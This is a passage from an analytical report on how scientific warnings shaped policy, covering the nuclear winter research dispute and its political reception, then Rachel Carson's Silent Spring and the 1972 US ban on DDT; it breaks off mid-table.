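Research on nuclear winter nearly stopped after the Cold War. In 2007 Toon and Turco returned to it with Alan Robock of Rutgers University and others, this time considering a war between India and Pakistan. In their scenario, each country explodes 50 weapons of 15 kilotons over crowded cities. Each weapon is about the size of the Hiroshima bomb and burns the same area, 13 square kilometres. The total yield is 1.5 megatons, or 1.5% of the 100 megatons in the smallest war that had alarmed people in 1983.

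They estimated fuel from population, at 11 tonnes per person, and calculated that up to about 5 million tonnes of soot would be produced, depending on the country attacked. Most of it started in the middle or upper troposphere and could rise on its own into the stratosphere. In their climate model, 5 million tonnes in the upper troposphere cooled the world by an average of 1.25 °C at the peak and reduced rainfall by about 10 per cent, with effects lasting roughly ten years. Ross (2025) points out in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that this would not be a nuclear winter as such, though the cooling could still do serious harm.

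The same researchers also reconsidered a war between the United States and Russia that produced 150 million tonnes of smoke. In *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective*, Tegmark (2015) describes their simulation as the first of nuclear winter to combine full models of the ocean and atmosphere, and the first to run for a decade. They found cooling at least as great as in the coldest part of the last ice age. Researchers in the 1980s had mostly calculated the first weeks or months, but the new results gave reason to expect years of cold, because the soot stayed in the stratosphere and the oceans were slow to recover.

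Part of the increase came from the inputs, however. The 1983 baseline had 225 million tonnes of smoke, of which only 30 per cent, or about 68 million tonnes, was black carbon. SCOPE had about 30 million tonnes left after the first day's rain. Recent studies describe the 150 million tonnes in the later simulation as soot, and if all of it is black carbon, this scenario has more than twice as much light-absorbing material as the 1983 one. The National Academies committee called the ratio of black carbon to other carbon in the smoke highly uncertain and crucial to the result, and a better climate model can't correct an error in the amount of soot used as input.

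### Does the soot reach the stratosphere?

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, tested the India–Pakistan result by simulating the fires themselves. They used fuel data from a generic suburb of an American city. Most of the soot in their simulation stayed below 12 km, roughly the height below which most weather occurs, and only 200,000 to 240,000 tonnes rose higher. The soot had no statistically significant effect on temperature or rainfall.

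They then ran their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the stratosphere, and the surface cooled by up to 2 °C. The two groups therefore largely agreed about what soot would do in the stratosphere but disagreed about whether it would get that high. The table traces the estimates through the National Academies' history, and its last column mixes cooling over land with global averages.

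| Study | War | Smoke or soot | Cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turco's group, 1983 | 5,000 megatons | 225 million tonnes of smoke | About 35 °C inland, before an allowance for oceans |
| National Research Council, 1985 | 6,500 megatons | 180 million tonnes of smoke | 10 to 20 °C |
| Toon, Robock and colleagues, 2007 | 100 weapons of 15 kilotons | 5 million tonnes of soot | 1.25 °C, global average |
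| Los Alamos, 2018 | Similar to 2007 | 0.20 to 0.24 million tonnes of soot above 12 km | Not statistically significant |
| Los Alamos, 2018, second run | None simulated | 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere | Up to 2 °C |

Critics have two main objections to the Los Alamos result. The first is that the simulation modelled a fire in an American suburb, which may have much less to burn than a dense South Asian city, and a weaker fire doesn't lift its smoke as high. The second is that the simulation left out moisture. When damp air rises and cools, its water vapour condenses and gives off heat, which drives the air higher, as in a thunderstorm. Later calculations suggest that a dry plume would have to be at least 60 °C hotter than its surroundings at a height of about 1 km to reach the tropical stratosphere, and that fires of this kind produce less than half that difference. With moisture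 included, the simulated plumes do reach the stratosphere. The Los Alamos group replied that the wildfires whose moist clouds reach such heights are exceptional, and that nobody had shown that a burning city would behave like them.

Ross sees a divide between university and civilian scientists, who mostly find severe effects, and scientists at the weapons laboratories, who mostly doubt them. The pattern is real, but it does not fit everyone. In 2020, scientists at Livermore, a weapons laboratory, simulated the plumes with moisture and found that soot collected at about 15 km, compared with about 8 km without the heat from condensation. Scouras and colleagues reviewed the regional-war studies published up to 2020 and found that most predicted global effects, with Los Alamos the exception.

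The Second World War provides the only direct evidence about nuclear firestorms, and very little of it. Carbon Brief's *Did bombing during second world war cool global temperature* describes an attempt to find a climate signal from the burning of 69 Japanese cities in 1945. Those fires covered 461 square kilometres over six months, whereas a single war in the India–Pakistan scenario burns about 1,300. The National Academies consider it unclear whether Hiroshima and Nagasaki affected the global environment.

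A more useful observation came in November 2026. Starr (2026), in *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail*, describes how David Romps, of the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues estimated the height of the Hiroshima smoke. The navigator of the *Enola Gay*, which dropped the bomb, wrote "CLOUD GONE" in his log 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 750 km away. According to a military memorandum, haze rather than the curve of the Earth had limited the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon. Romps's group reconstructed how the air would have bent the light that day and ran 100,000 simulations to allow for errors in the aircraft's position and the weather. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that the cloud had reached at least 11.3 km.

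This supports the view that a city fire can send smoke into the upper troposphere, where self-lofting might carry it higher. But 11.3 km is slightly below the 12 km line that the Los Alamos group used, and the height of the cloud's top doesn't show how much soot reached it. The estimate also depends on the memorandum being right about the haze.

### Famine estimates and the 2025 review

According to AIP, recent models, including a 2022 study of world food supplies, imply that a full-scale war would kill perhaps half of humanity, and that even a regional war would starve many more people than the bombs killed. These estimates depend on soot reaching the stratosphere, how crops respond to sudden cold, and how people respond to the loss of crops. Traders and governments might move food to where people need it, or they might hoard it.

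Congress asked for a review because the studies contradicted one another, and the National Academies published it in June 2025. The committee set out four wars for future researchers to model, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It assumed that a country would use about half of its stockpile, and noted that many earlier studies had involved tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. It did no modelling of its own and did not calculate the cooling or deaths from any of the four wars. Ross observes that it also largely avoided judging which existing studies were more credible. *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* (Salem, 2025) reports that, at the launch, the National Academies asked researchers to study the whole "realm of possible outcomes" instead of concentrating on the worst wars.

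The committee's main recommendation was for several groups to run their models on the same inputs and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. This would at least show whether two forecasts differ because they model the atmosphere differently or because they model the fires differently. Scouras and colleagues had found studies hard to compare because some describe each target and explosion in detail, while others start with an assumed quantity of smoke.

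Estimates of nuclear winter's severity fell in the 1980s, rose after 2007 and remain in dispute, so neither "debunked" nor "vindicated" fits. Even the Los Alamos model shows cooling when it contains enough soot high in the atmosphere. But the newer studies that find severe cooling assume different wars from those assumed in 1983, and they rely on the steps that the National Academies found least certain.

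### Work in 2026

Some of the newest research returns to ozone, the subject Crutzen and Birks started with. Le Page (2026), in *A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer*, reports climate modelling by Zhihong Zhuo of the University of Quebec in Montreal and her team. They found that a fairly small war in the tropics could damage the ozone layer as much as a larger one between the United States and Russia. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) puts the additional deaths from a regional war in the thousands. That study reuses earlier simulations with 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot, so it cannot help settle whether that much soot would reach the ozone layer.

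Measurements would do more to narrow the dispute. In August 2026 a research aircraft sampled wildfire smoke over New Mexico at about 12 km, a height at which forecasters rarely have data, according to NASA (2026). Toon listed other needs in the announcement of an October lecture at Stanford, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). He said satellites can now measure the size and type of buildings, which would improve estimates of fuel, but nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings. He also said no federal agency had started a research programme in response to the National Academies' report. Toon was one of the original five authors, so he has a stake in the dispute. He still thinks environmental change and social breakdown could kill nearly everyone on the planet, though he says these deaths are difficult to predict.

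A United Nations scientific panel is due to report in 2027 on the physical and social effects of nuclear war at local, regional and planetary scales. According to Ross, it will be the first UN study of the environmental effects since 1988. Unless someone measures the smoke from burning buildings before then, the panel will have to estimate it from other kinds of fire, as SCOPE did in 1986.

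## What the nuclear winter warning did to policy and to its authors' reputations

The American government settled on its response to nuclear winter in March 1985, when the first results from three-dimensional models were only beginning to arrive. Congress had followed the subject since September 1982, when it held hearings on Crutzen and Birks's smoke paper. GovInfo's *Sagan, Carl*, an index entry for the Congressional Record, lists an article called "Nuclear Winter" under 31 October 1983, the day after Sagan's article appeared in *Parade*. According to Scouras and colleagues, scientists on both sides of the dispute testified before Congress in 1984 and in March 1985.

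The warning also quickly brought in research money. *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), the Defense Secretary's report to Congress, shows the Defense Department's spending on the subject rising from $400,000 in fiscal year 1983 to $1.5 million in 1985. A General Accounting Office report, in a copy held by the National Security Archive, puts funding from all agencies at about $3.5 million in 1985 and $5.5 million in 1986. This increase in funding is the best-documented effect of the warning, and government money helped pay for the models that corrected the first estimates.

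### The Pentagon's answer

Congress had required Weinberger's report by law, wanting to know what nuclear winter meant for strategy, targeting, arms control and civil defence. Weinberger accepted that smoke and dust from a major attack could behave roughly as Turco's group had described, but said that nobody could predict how serious the effects would be, "even in gross terms". He quoted a Pentagon task force, which thought that, given current knowledge, a nuclear war might be followed by months of freezing or might have no long-term effects on the climate.

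Weinberger called this consistent with the National Academy's 1984 report, but the Academy's panel had given more weight to the danger. It found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless one of the uncertain quantities lay near the mild end of its range or the panel had overlooked something.

He concluded that deterrence, arms control and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles in flight, remained "fundamentally sound". He thought the science was too immature to justify new measures against climatic effects, yet he said the mere possibility of those effects made modernising the arsenal more urgent. He also suggested that a single layer of missile defence, which nobody had built, might limit the climatic damage more than any arms cuts the Soviet Union was likely to accept soon.

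Malhotra and Jaworek (2023), in *Global Effects of Nuclear Conflict*, report that even Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, called the document "mostly mush". Congress asked for a fuller one, and in March 1986 the department repeated its conclusions. The Los Angeles Times' *Sagan Clashes With Defense Official on 'Nuclear Winter' Study* describes the disagreement at a hearing in March 1985. Richard Perle, a senior Pentagon official, said the best protection against nuclear winter was an effective deterrent. Sagan called missile defence a "Maginot Line in the sky", and proposed that American and Soviet scientists study the problem together. Perle refused, saying that Soviet scientists let politics taint their findings. Congress later told the administration to discuss joint studies with Moscow anyway.

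In private, some analysts took the strategic implications more seriously. In January 1985 J.J. Gertler of RAND, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, considered what would happen if people came to believe in nuclear winter. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe with nuclear weapons if necessary. If using them would also ruin American harvests, the promise would be harder to believe, and the Soviet Union might risk a conventional invasion. Gertler recommended avoiding cities and forests as targets, using less powerful weapons, and encouraging the Soviets to take nuclear winter seriously.

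His last recommendation follows from how deterrence works. *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023) explains that each side gains if only its opponent fears nuclear winter, because the opponent will then hesitate to carry out its threats. A government therefore has a reason to play down the danger whatever it believes, so the Pentagon's public calm is poor evidence of what its analysts thought.

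Scouras and colleagues find that the nuclear winter warning has had very little effect, if any, on American strategy, and that no nuclear state appears to have changed its war plans because of it. Weinberger reported that the total yield of the American stockpile had already fallen by nearly a factor of four over about twenty years, largely because more accurate weapons need less explosive force. These reviews rely on open and declassified documents, so a secret change in targeting is possible, but they contain no evidence of one.

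### One finding, several policies

Most governments and campaigners found that nuclear winter supported what they already wanted. The examples in the table come mainly from Martin and from Scouras and colleagues.

| Who | Conclusion drawn from nuclear winter | Earlier position |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan | Make deep cuts in nuclear arsenals | Had helped write the arms-control section of President Carter's farewell address |
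| US Defense Department | Keep deterrence strong, modernise weapons and develop missile defence | Was already doing all of this |
| Soviet government | The United States should accept Soviet arms proposals | Was already pressing for this |
| Australian government | Keep American bases, since Australia would suffer from a war in any case | Was already an American ally |
| Some Third World governments | The nuclear powers should disarm | Had said so since the 1960s |

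Barrie Pittock, the main promoter of nuclear winter in Australia, used the same research to argue against the American alliance.

People could disagree like this in good faith because a forecast of cold and famine does not by itself imply a policy. The dispute between Sagan and the Pentagon was about whether leaders could be trusted with nuclear weapons indefinitely, which more accurate climate models could not have settled. Sagan thought that people and machines would eventually fail, so the weapons had to be eliminated. Defenders of existing policy pointed out that deterrence had kept the peace in Europe since 1945.

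### The threshold and the case for deep cuts

Sagan's proposal depended on a threshold. He estimated that somewhere between 500 and 2,000 warheads worldwide were enough to cause a nuclear winter. If the world kept fewer than that, no mistake by a leader or a computer could cause one, and he called staying below the threshold "elementary planetary hygiene". The threshold was politically useful because it turned a general wish for fewer weapons into a specific target for negotiators.

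The warning gave opponents something to attack. Weinberger said that nobody could predict what level of attack would set off the effects, and that the arms cuts achievable in the near term would probably not reduce the consequences of a large war by much. When Thompson and Schneider questioned the sharp threshold in 1986, Sagan's target for arms cuts lost much of its scientific support. Critics such as Seitz treated the milder estimates as a refutation of the whole theory.

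Even without a threshold, though, there is still a case for cuts. If the damage grows gradually with the amount of smoke, every city removed from a target list helps, and no particular stockpile size is safe. Scouras and colleagues worry that aiming for a world completely safe from nuclear winter may distract people from smaller steps that would make the worst outcomes less severe. The later research on India and Pakistan also suggests that Sagan's number was too high, because if 100 small weapons can harm harvests around the world, 1,000 are not safe. Some of those researchers have concluded that only complete disarmament would remove the danger.

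### Did the warning help to end the arms race?

The world's arsenals have fallen from a peak of about 70,000 warheads to about 13,000, which is still more than six times the top of Sagan's range. The best evidence that the nuclear winter warning contributed to this fall comes from Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader in 1985. Smithsonian magazine reports he named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. He told the journalist Mark Hertsgaard in 2000 that learning about nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. In a film by Retro Report, the physicist Frank von Hippel says Gorbachev has testified that the warning affected him.

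Soviet scientists probably helped to bring nuclear winter to Gorbachev's attention. Martin writes that some of those close to him seem to have used it to influence Soviet disarmament proposals. The Soviet government also used it as propaganda. Weinberger complained that a widely publicised Soviet study had used a borrowed, obsolete American climate model, and that the Soviet government had ignored American requests for data from its nuclear tests and large fires. His department had an interest in discrediting the Soviet work, but the complaint was specific, and the borrowed model meant that the Soviet result was not an independent confirmation.

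Soviet officials were less receptive to the idea when their own citizens took it up. Knoblauch (2014), reviewing work by the historian Paul Rubinson, describes how Vladimir Brodsky, a member of an unofficial peace group in Moscow, publicised nuclear winter at demonstrations. The authorities put him on trial for "aggravated hooliganism". Rubinson argues that the theory had a deeper effect in the Soviet Union than in the United States, where Congress largely ignored its implications.

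There are good reasons to doubt that the warning had much effect on the treaties. The first agreement to abolish an entire class of nuclear missiles, signed in December 1987, covered weapons that the Reagan administration had offered to eliminate in 1981, before anyone had calculated a nuclear winter. It did not cover long-range missiles. The Soviet economy was also in trouble, which gave Gorbachev a strong reason to spend less on arms. His later remarks may be sincere, but a leader looking back may prefer to say he acted because of a danger to all humanity rather than a shortage of money.

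Reagan called nuclear winter "theoretically possible", according to the National Security Archive (2022). But he used it to justify SDI, which Gorbachev opposed. Scouras and colleagues find no definitive evidence that the warning significantly affected arms reductions. It probably added to the reasons Gorbachev already had for reducing arms.

### What other scientists thought of the authors

Colleagues disagreed about Turco's group even at the height of the dispute. The American Physical Society gave the group, together with Crutzen and Birks, its Leo Szilard Award for Physics in the Public Interest. A 1984 progress report at Livermore said that the remaining questions "should not detract from the credit" the group deserved.

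Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb and helped to found Livermore, was their most influential critic. He called Sagan a "propagandizer". But Ross notes that Teller did not directly deny that a nuclear war could cool the climate, and that he argued too much was unknown to say. This was a reasonable scientific position. Teller also had a large stake in the outcome because he promoted SDI. Malhotra and Jaworek report that the Pentagon drew on his presentations for its second report to Congress. Sagan replied that Teller's objections had "no quantitative foundation". The feud outlasted the Cold War. According to Skeptic's *An Uneasy Alliance Over*, they later agreed that asteroids were a real danger to the Earth and both accepted invitations to speak at a 1993 conference on the subject, but Teller refused to meet Sagan.

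Seitz, who wanted to maintain American military strength, went further and called nuclear winter a "pernicious fantasy" that endangered crisis management. The Livermore study counts against his charge that politics had produced the scientific result, but his complaints about the publicity were better supported.

The warning also had critics who were not hawks. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to the theory, quotes George Rathjens of MIT, a veteran advocate of arms control, calling nuclear winter "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public" that he could remember. In *Nature* in 1986, the climatologist Kerry Emanuel wrote that the subject had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity". The blogger obviously chose these remarks for effect, and they do not show how many scientists agreed, but they do show that its authors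 lost some respect because of the campaign among people who had no weapons programme to defend.

Both sides had institutional interests. Ross, writing in the magazine of the Arms Control Association, emphasises those of the weapons laboratories. The laboratories benefit from demand for weapons, and there is less reason to build weapons for a first strike if it would bring famine to the country that launched it. He says their scientists still do not collaborate on this subject with university researchers, whom they call "the nuclear winter community".

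But university scientists had interests too. The peace movement gave them an eager audience, and Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for one of the newer studies. Martin also found that several participants had taken similar sides in earlier disputes. Ehrlich, for example, had long warned of ecological disaster, while *Nature*'s editor, John Maddox, had written a book attacking such warnings. A reader can use this background to guess which results each scientist will check most carefully, but not to determine who is right about the smoke.

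### The Academy vote of 1992

In 1992 the National Academy of Sciences voted against electing Sagan. People often treat this as punishment for his public campaigning, including on nuclear winter. Members do not have to explain their votes, so the only way to test the claim is to consider other explanations for the result and how the Academy treated others who gave the same warning.

There are at least two other explanations for the Academy's vote. One is that members thought Sagan had done too little of the research himself. The Center for Inquiry (2007), in a sympathetic account, calls him an "idea person" who usually left the details to others and published mostly with collaborators. The other is that scientists looked down on him as a populariser. A contributor to Skeptic (2009) asked a well-known particle physicist how the Academy would vote if it could consider Sagan again. The physicist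 answered "The same", although by then the nuclear winter dispute was long past its peak. Both doubts were older than the *Parade* article, and Harvard had refused Sagan tenure in 1968.

The Academy's election of other scientists who gave the warning also counts against nuclear winter as the main cause of Sagan's rejection. Ehrlich had been less guarded than Sagan at the Washington conference, and the Academy elected him less than two years later, in 1985. It elected Schneider in 2002. These are only two people, in different fields, and Sagan was much more closely identified with the warning. Nuclear winter may well have lost him some votes, especially among physicists who sided with Teller, but there is no good evidence that it decided the result. Two years after rejecting him, the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal for communicating science, which fits the idea that members valued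 him as a communicator but doubted him as a researcher.

### Schneider and the other authors

Schneider is the obvious comparison with Sagan, because he lowered the estimate in public. He had published some of the early three-dimensional results in 1984, and two years later he and Thompson presented their milder "nuclear fall" in *Foreign Affairs*, where Sagan had argued for deep cuts. Schneider also objected when others used the revision to dismiss nuclear winter altogether, writing to the *Wall Street Journal* about it in November 1986. His career prospered, with a MacArthur fellowship in 1992, the year of Sagan's rejection, and a role as a leading author of the IPCC's reports.

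Stephen Schneider's reputation rested mostly on his research on global warming, so his career is weak evidence of how correcting the nuclear winter estimate affected his standing. The correction may have helped with colleagues, but it did not protect him from political attacks. In 1989 he told *Discover* that scientists who want to be heard feel pressure to offer "scary scenarios" and leave out their doubts, and that each has to balance being effective with being honest. He added that he hoped to be both. For years, opponents of climate policy quoted the remark without that last sentence.

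Turco and Toon also kept their standing as researchers. They helped lower the estimate in 1990, and leading journals published their later work on regional wars. Crutzen shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in chemistry for his research on ozone. As *Smithsonian* magazine notes, the public tended to associate nuclear winter with Sagan alone, so he drew most of the criticism. His co-authors faced the same scientific objections but much less personal hostility.

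### Officials and the public

Despite some distrust, officials accepted enough of the science to fund more of it. But government experts on nuclear weapons had completely missed the effect, and Scouras and colleagues suggest that the experts' chagrin turned into resentment and then scepticism. Scouras and colleagues also think the scientists made this worse by proposing unrealistic disarmament plans and attacking the morality of people who supported deterrence. This is three analysts' interpretation, not a survey result, but it fits how the Pentagon consulted the scientists about smoke while ignoring their advice about strategy.

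Most of the evidence about Sagan's public reputation comes from his audiences and invitations. He warned tens of millions of Americans about nuclear winter in a television discussion that followed *The Day After*, a 1983 drama about nuclear war, and Pope John Paul II invited him to discuss the subject. The columnist William F. Buckley called him "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". In 1984 a group of physicists and astronomers who supported SDI founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which pressed news organisations to balance criticism of missile defence with favourable views. It later used the same methods against climate science. These events show that the publicity helped to provoke an organised opposition, which lasted longer than public interest in nuclear winter, but they don't show that most people stopped trusting Sagan.

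That interest had largely faded by January 2023, when Paul Ingram of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk surveyed 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States. *Public awareness of 'nuclear winter' too low given current risks, argues expert* (2023), the university's announcement, describes an experiment in which half of the participants in each country saw graphics about the effects of nuclear winter before reading an invented news story about a Russian nuclear attack on Ukraine. Support for nuclear retaliation was 16 per cent lower among the Americans who saw the graphics and 13 per cent lower among the British. Fewer than one in five people supported retaliation overall, so these must be relative differences, equivalent to perhaps two or three people in every hundred.

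The survey also asked where people had heard of nuclear winter. The most common answer in both countries was that they remembered it from the 1980s, but only 5.4 per cent of British respondents and 9 per cent of Americans said so. In Britain 3.2 per cent said recent media or culture and 1.6 per cent said recent academic studies, compared with 7.5 and 5.2 per cent in the United States.

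## How a popular book led to a pesticide ban: Silent Spring and DDT

The nuclear winter warning brought in research money but did not visibly change American strategy, whereas an earlier warning about pesticides ended in a ban. In 1962 Rachel Carson, a marine biologist and best-selling author, published *Silent Spring*, which argued that DDT and related insecticides were killing wildlife and could cause cancer in people. Ten years later the US government cancelled nearly all uses of DDT.

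Chemists first made DDT in 1874, but nobody knew how well it killed insects until 1939. The United States produced it in large quantities during the Second World War to control typhus and malaria. Farmers began using it after 1945 because it was cheap and kept working long after they sprayed it.

Scientists had been warning about this persistence since the mid-1940s, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *DDT Regulatory History* (1975), but *Silent Spring* gave the subject a mass audience. DDT use was already falling when the book came out. The Department of Agriculture had begun to phase DDT out of its own spraying programmes in 1958, and national use had peaked in 1959 at nearly 80 million pounds a year.

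### The book and the attacks on it

Carson drew most of her evidence from other people's research. In several Midwestern towns, crews had sprayed elm trees with DDT to kill the beetles that spread Dutch elm disease. Earthworms ate the fallen leaves and stored the DDT, and robins ate the worms and died. Carson also described how insects became resistant to the sprays. She reported that government scientists had found suspicious liver tumours in animals fed DDT but were unsure how to classify them, and that Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute now rated DDT a "chemical carcinogen".

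The book opens with an imaginary town where the birds have vanished, the livestock sicken and children die. Carson told readers that no single town had suffered all of this, but that each disaster had happened somewhere. The town was a scenario in the sense used in this report, and the chemical company Monsanto replied with another, a parody called "The Desolate Year", in which insects overrun a United States without pesticides.

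Other companies were more hostile. Velsicol, which made two of the insecticides Carson criticised, wrote to her publisher to try to stop the book. Robert White-Stevens, a biochemist at American Cyanamid, said on television that following her teachings would return humanity to the Dark Ages. Pesticides did have real benefits, but Carson had written that it was "not my contention that chemical insecticides must never be used". Neither Monsanto's parody nor White-Stevens's remark explained why the robins had died.

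### The 1963 report

President Kennedy asked his science advisers to look into the matter. A nine-member panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee wrote *Use of Pesticides* (1963). Its members included James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. The panel reviewed existing studies and the government's procedures for approving pesticides, but ran no experiments of its own.

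The panel largely agreed with Carson about wildlife. Up to about 80 per cent of birds had died in areas heavily sprayed against Dutch elm disease. In New Brunswick, spraying forests with half a pound of DDT per acre had nearly wiped out that year's young salmon in the Miramichi River in 1954, and again in 1956.

The panel also gave figures for one of Carson's main examples, Clear Lake in California. The water contained 0.02 parts per million of TDE, a close relative of DDT. The plankton contained 250 times as much, 5 parts per million, and the fat of the fish contained hundreds to thousands of parts per million. Diving birds called grebes ate the fish and died. Such chemicals dissolve in fat and break down slowly, so an animal can take them in from food faster than it gets rid of them.

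The panel was much less worried about DDT's effects on people. Volunteers had taken up to 35 milligrams a day for months, until their body fat contained more than 20 times the national average of DDT, and showed no apparent ill effects over 18 months of observation. Rats fed 5 parts per million had liver changes but no tumours. The panel warned that these studies were too limited to predict long-term effects. It also reported that the related insecticides dieldrin and aldrin had caused a fourfold increase in liver tumours in mice. This evidence supported Carson's suspicion of the whole family of chemicals better than her case against DDT itself.

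The panel went further in its recommendations than most of its findings on human health would suggest. It said that "elimination of the use of persistent toxic pesticides should be the goal", but that the first restrictions should exempt the control of disease-carrying insects. It also objected to a rule that forced the Department of Agriculture to register a pesticide "under protest" if the maker insisted, even after the department had refused it. Congress abolished that rule in 1964.

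### Eggshells

Carson had reported that bald eagles were raising very few young, but she could not fully explain why. The best explanation came after her death in 1964. In 1967 the British ecologist Derek Ratcliffe compared birds' eggs collected in different years, many of them from private collections, and found that the shells of peregrine falcons and some other birds of prey had become lighter for their size since the late 1940s. Joseph Hickey and Daniel Anderson reported similar changes in American birds the following year.

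The timing fitted the spread of DDT, but other things had also changed since the war. Researchers measured DDE, the substance that DDT mostly turns into in an animal's body, and found that eggs containing more of it tended to have thinner shells. Captive birds fed DDE also laid eggs with thinner shells. A bird's eggshell forms in a gland that takes calcium from the blood, and DDE interferes with an enzyme that pumps the calcium. The thin shells break during incubation.

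EPA's *DDT* (1975), a review of the ban written for Congress, reported that this mechanism had become known since 1972. None of the other chemicals tested thinned eggshells as DDE did. Shells were also getting thicker again as DDE residues fell, and the number of young ospreys fledging off Long Island had risen from 4 to 26 a year. The osprey numbers are small, but this recovery is what one would expect if DDE had been the cause.

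*Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, a 2026 review, attributes the peregrine falcon's early decline mainly to aldrin, dieldrin and heptachlor rather than to DDT. Farmers treated seeds with these chemicals, which poisoned birds outright. Carson had criticised them too, so this finding corrects the popular story about DDT more than it corrects her book.

### Lawsuits and a new agency

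Evidence about ospreys also helped bring DDT into court. The founders of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) sued to stop its use in Suffolk County, on Long Island. According to EDF's *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar*, they showed that local ospreys were breeding poorly and that unhatched eggs contained high concentrations of DDT. EDF says this lawsuit "ultimately led" to the national ban, but that account leaves out several years of work by scientists, officials and judges.

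In October 1969, EDF and other groups asked the Secretary of Agriculture to cancel every registration of DDT, and to suspend its use while he decided. Without a registration, a pesticide could not legally be sold across state lines. The Secretary began to cancel some uses but did not answer the request for a suspension. In May 1970 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled that his silence amounted to a refusal, which the court could review.

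By then the Secretary accepted that large doses of DDT had caused cancer in test animals, which the 1963 panel had not found. He said the effect of small doses on people was unknown. He also found that DDT was toxic to certain birds, bees and fish, but found no evidence that it harmed the vast majority of other species it was not meant to kill. He wanted to reduce its use gradually while studies continued.

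In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Ruckelshaus* (1971), the D.C. Circuit decided that this was not enough. It held that the government had to start the cancellation process whenever there was a "substantial question" about a pesticide's safety, and that the manufacturer then had to prove the product was safe. Uncertainty now counted against the product, though the ruling added no evidence about DDT. The court also said that officials should give more weight to a pesticide's value against disease than to its value to a commercial crop.

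The order went to William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the EPA, because the new agency had taken over pesticide regulation in December 1970. He issued the cancellation notices in January 1971 but refused to suspend sales in the meantime because he saw no evidence of an imminent hazard. Montrose Chemical, the last American manufacturer of DDT, used its right to ask for a scientific advisory committee, but in September the committee confirmed the hazards and recommended suspending DDT or rapidly reducing its use.

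### The hearing and the order

The industry also had a right to a public hearing, which ran from August 1971 to March 1972. The EPA's examiner, Edmund Sweeney, heard 125 witnesses, and the transcript filled more than 9,000 pages. In April he recommended keeping almost all of the remaining registrations. He thought that DDT's benefits to public health were well established and that the evidence of harm to people was skimpy because it came from a few experiments on animals.

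William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, reviewed the case and overruled the hearing examiner on 14 June 1972. He emphasised that DDT lasts for years, spreads far from where people use it and builds up in fat. He also found that it might cause cancer in people and harmed fish, birds and other wildlife. He conceded that some substitutes were more poisonous in the short run, and delayed the ban until the end of the year so that farmers could learn to use them safely. The main remaining use covered by the ban was on cotton.

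Both sides appealed, the industry because the order went too far and EDF because it did not go far enough. The D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1973) upheld the order. The judges found a "great mass of often inconsistent evidence" that was enough to support Ruckelshaus's decision but might also have supported the opposite one. They noted that Sweeney was a specialist in coal mine accidents with no particular expertise in the subject. They also said they were not deciding whether they would have banned DDT themselves. The ruling therefore shows that the record reasonably supported the decision, but not that it proved DDT dangerous to people.

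Sweeney had a good point about human health. Three years later, the EPA's own review said that valid studies of DDT's effects on people were "still lacking". But Ruckelshaus could accept Sweeney's point and still ban DDT, because the case based on its persistence and effects on wildlife did not depend on the cancer evidence.

He had political reasons as well. According to *Early history of EPA* (2015), a blog post, the decision helped to give the EPA the activist image he wanted and showed how public pressure could affect its policy. His reasoning therefore deserves a close look, though the scientific committees had recommended much the same thing before he took office.

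The cost to farmers was modest overall. Estimates at the hearing had ranged up to $54 million a year for cotton, but the EPA's 1975 review put the actual figure at about $7.75 million. Most of that fell on about 10,000 farms in the Southeast, which paid an average of more than $600 a year each. The EPA was reviewing its own decision, so it had an interest in finding a low cost.

### What the committees did for the warning

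One government committee reported on DDT in 1965 and two more in 1969, before the lawsuit that reached the EPA. Like the 1963 panel, all three recommended phasing out DDT over a limited period. By 1972, an official who distrusted Carson or had never read her book could rely on the committees' reports to support a ban.

The committees also separated Carson's stronger claims from her weaker ones. The 1963 panel endorsed her claims about wildlife but not those about DDT and cancer, and it publicly credited *Silent Spring* with making people aware that pesticides were toxic. This gave her credibility with officials that the industry's attacks could not easily undermine. It also meant that if the cancer claim later failed, the failure would not discredit the whole warning.

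Nuclear winter had an assessment body too, but Sagan and Weinberger claimed its support for opposite policies. The pesticide committees had an easier job because they could examine dead birds and contaminated fish, while nobody could observe the climate after a nuclear war. The committees also recommended a policy, which made it harder for opposing sides to cite the same report. But their agreement is less impressive than the number of reports suggests, because they reviewed much of the same research.

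### How Carson's claims have fared

| Claim | Support in the early 1960s | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Insecticides kill birds and build up in food chains | Strong, from robins, grebes and other wildlife | Confirmed, with eggshell thinning as a further harm |
| Insects become resistant | Strong, with more than 100 resistant pests by 1963 | Confirmed, including in cotton pests |
| DDT causes cancer in people | Weak, from uncertain tumours in laboratory animals | Clear tumours in mice, but limited and conflicting evidence from people |

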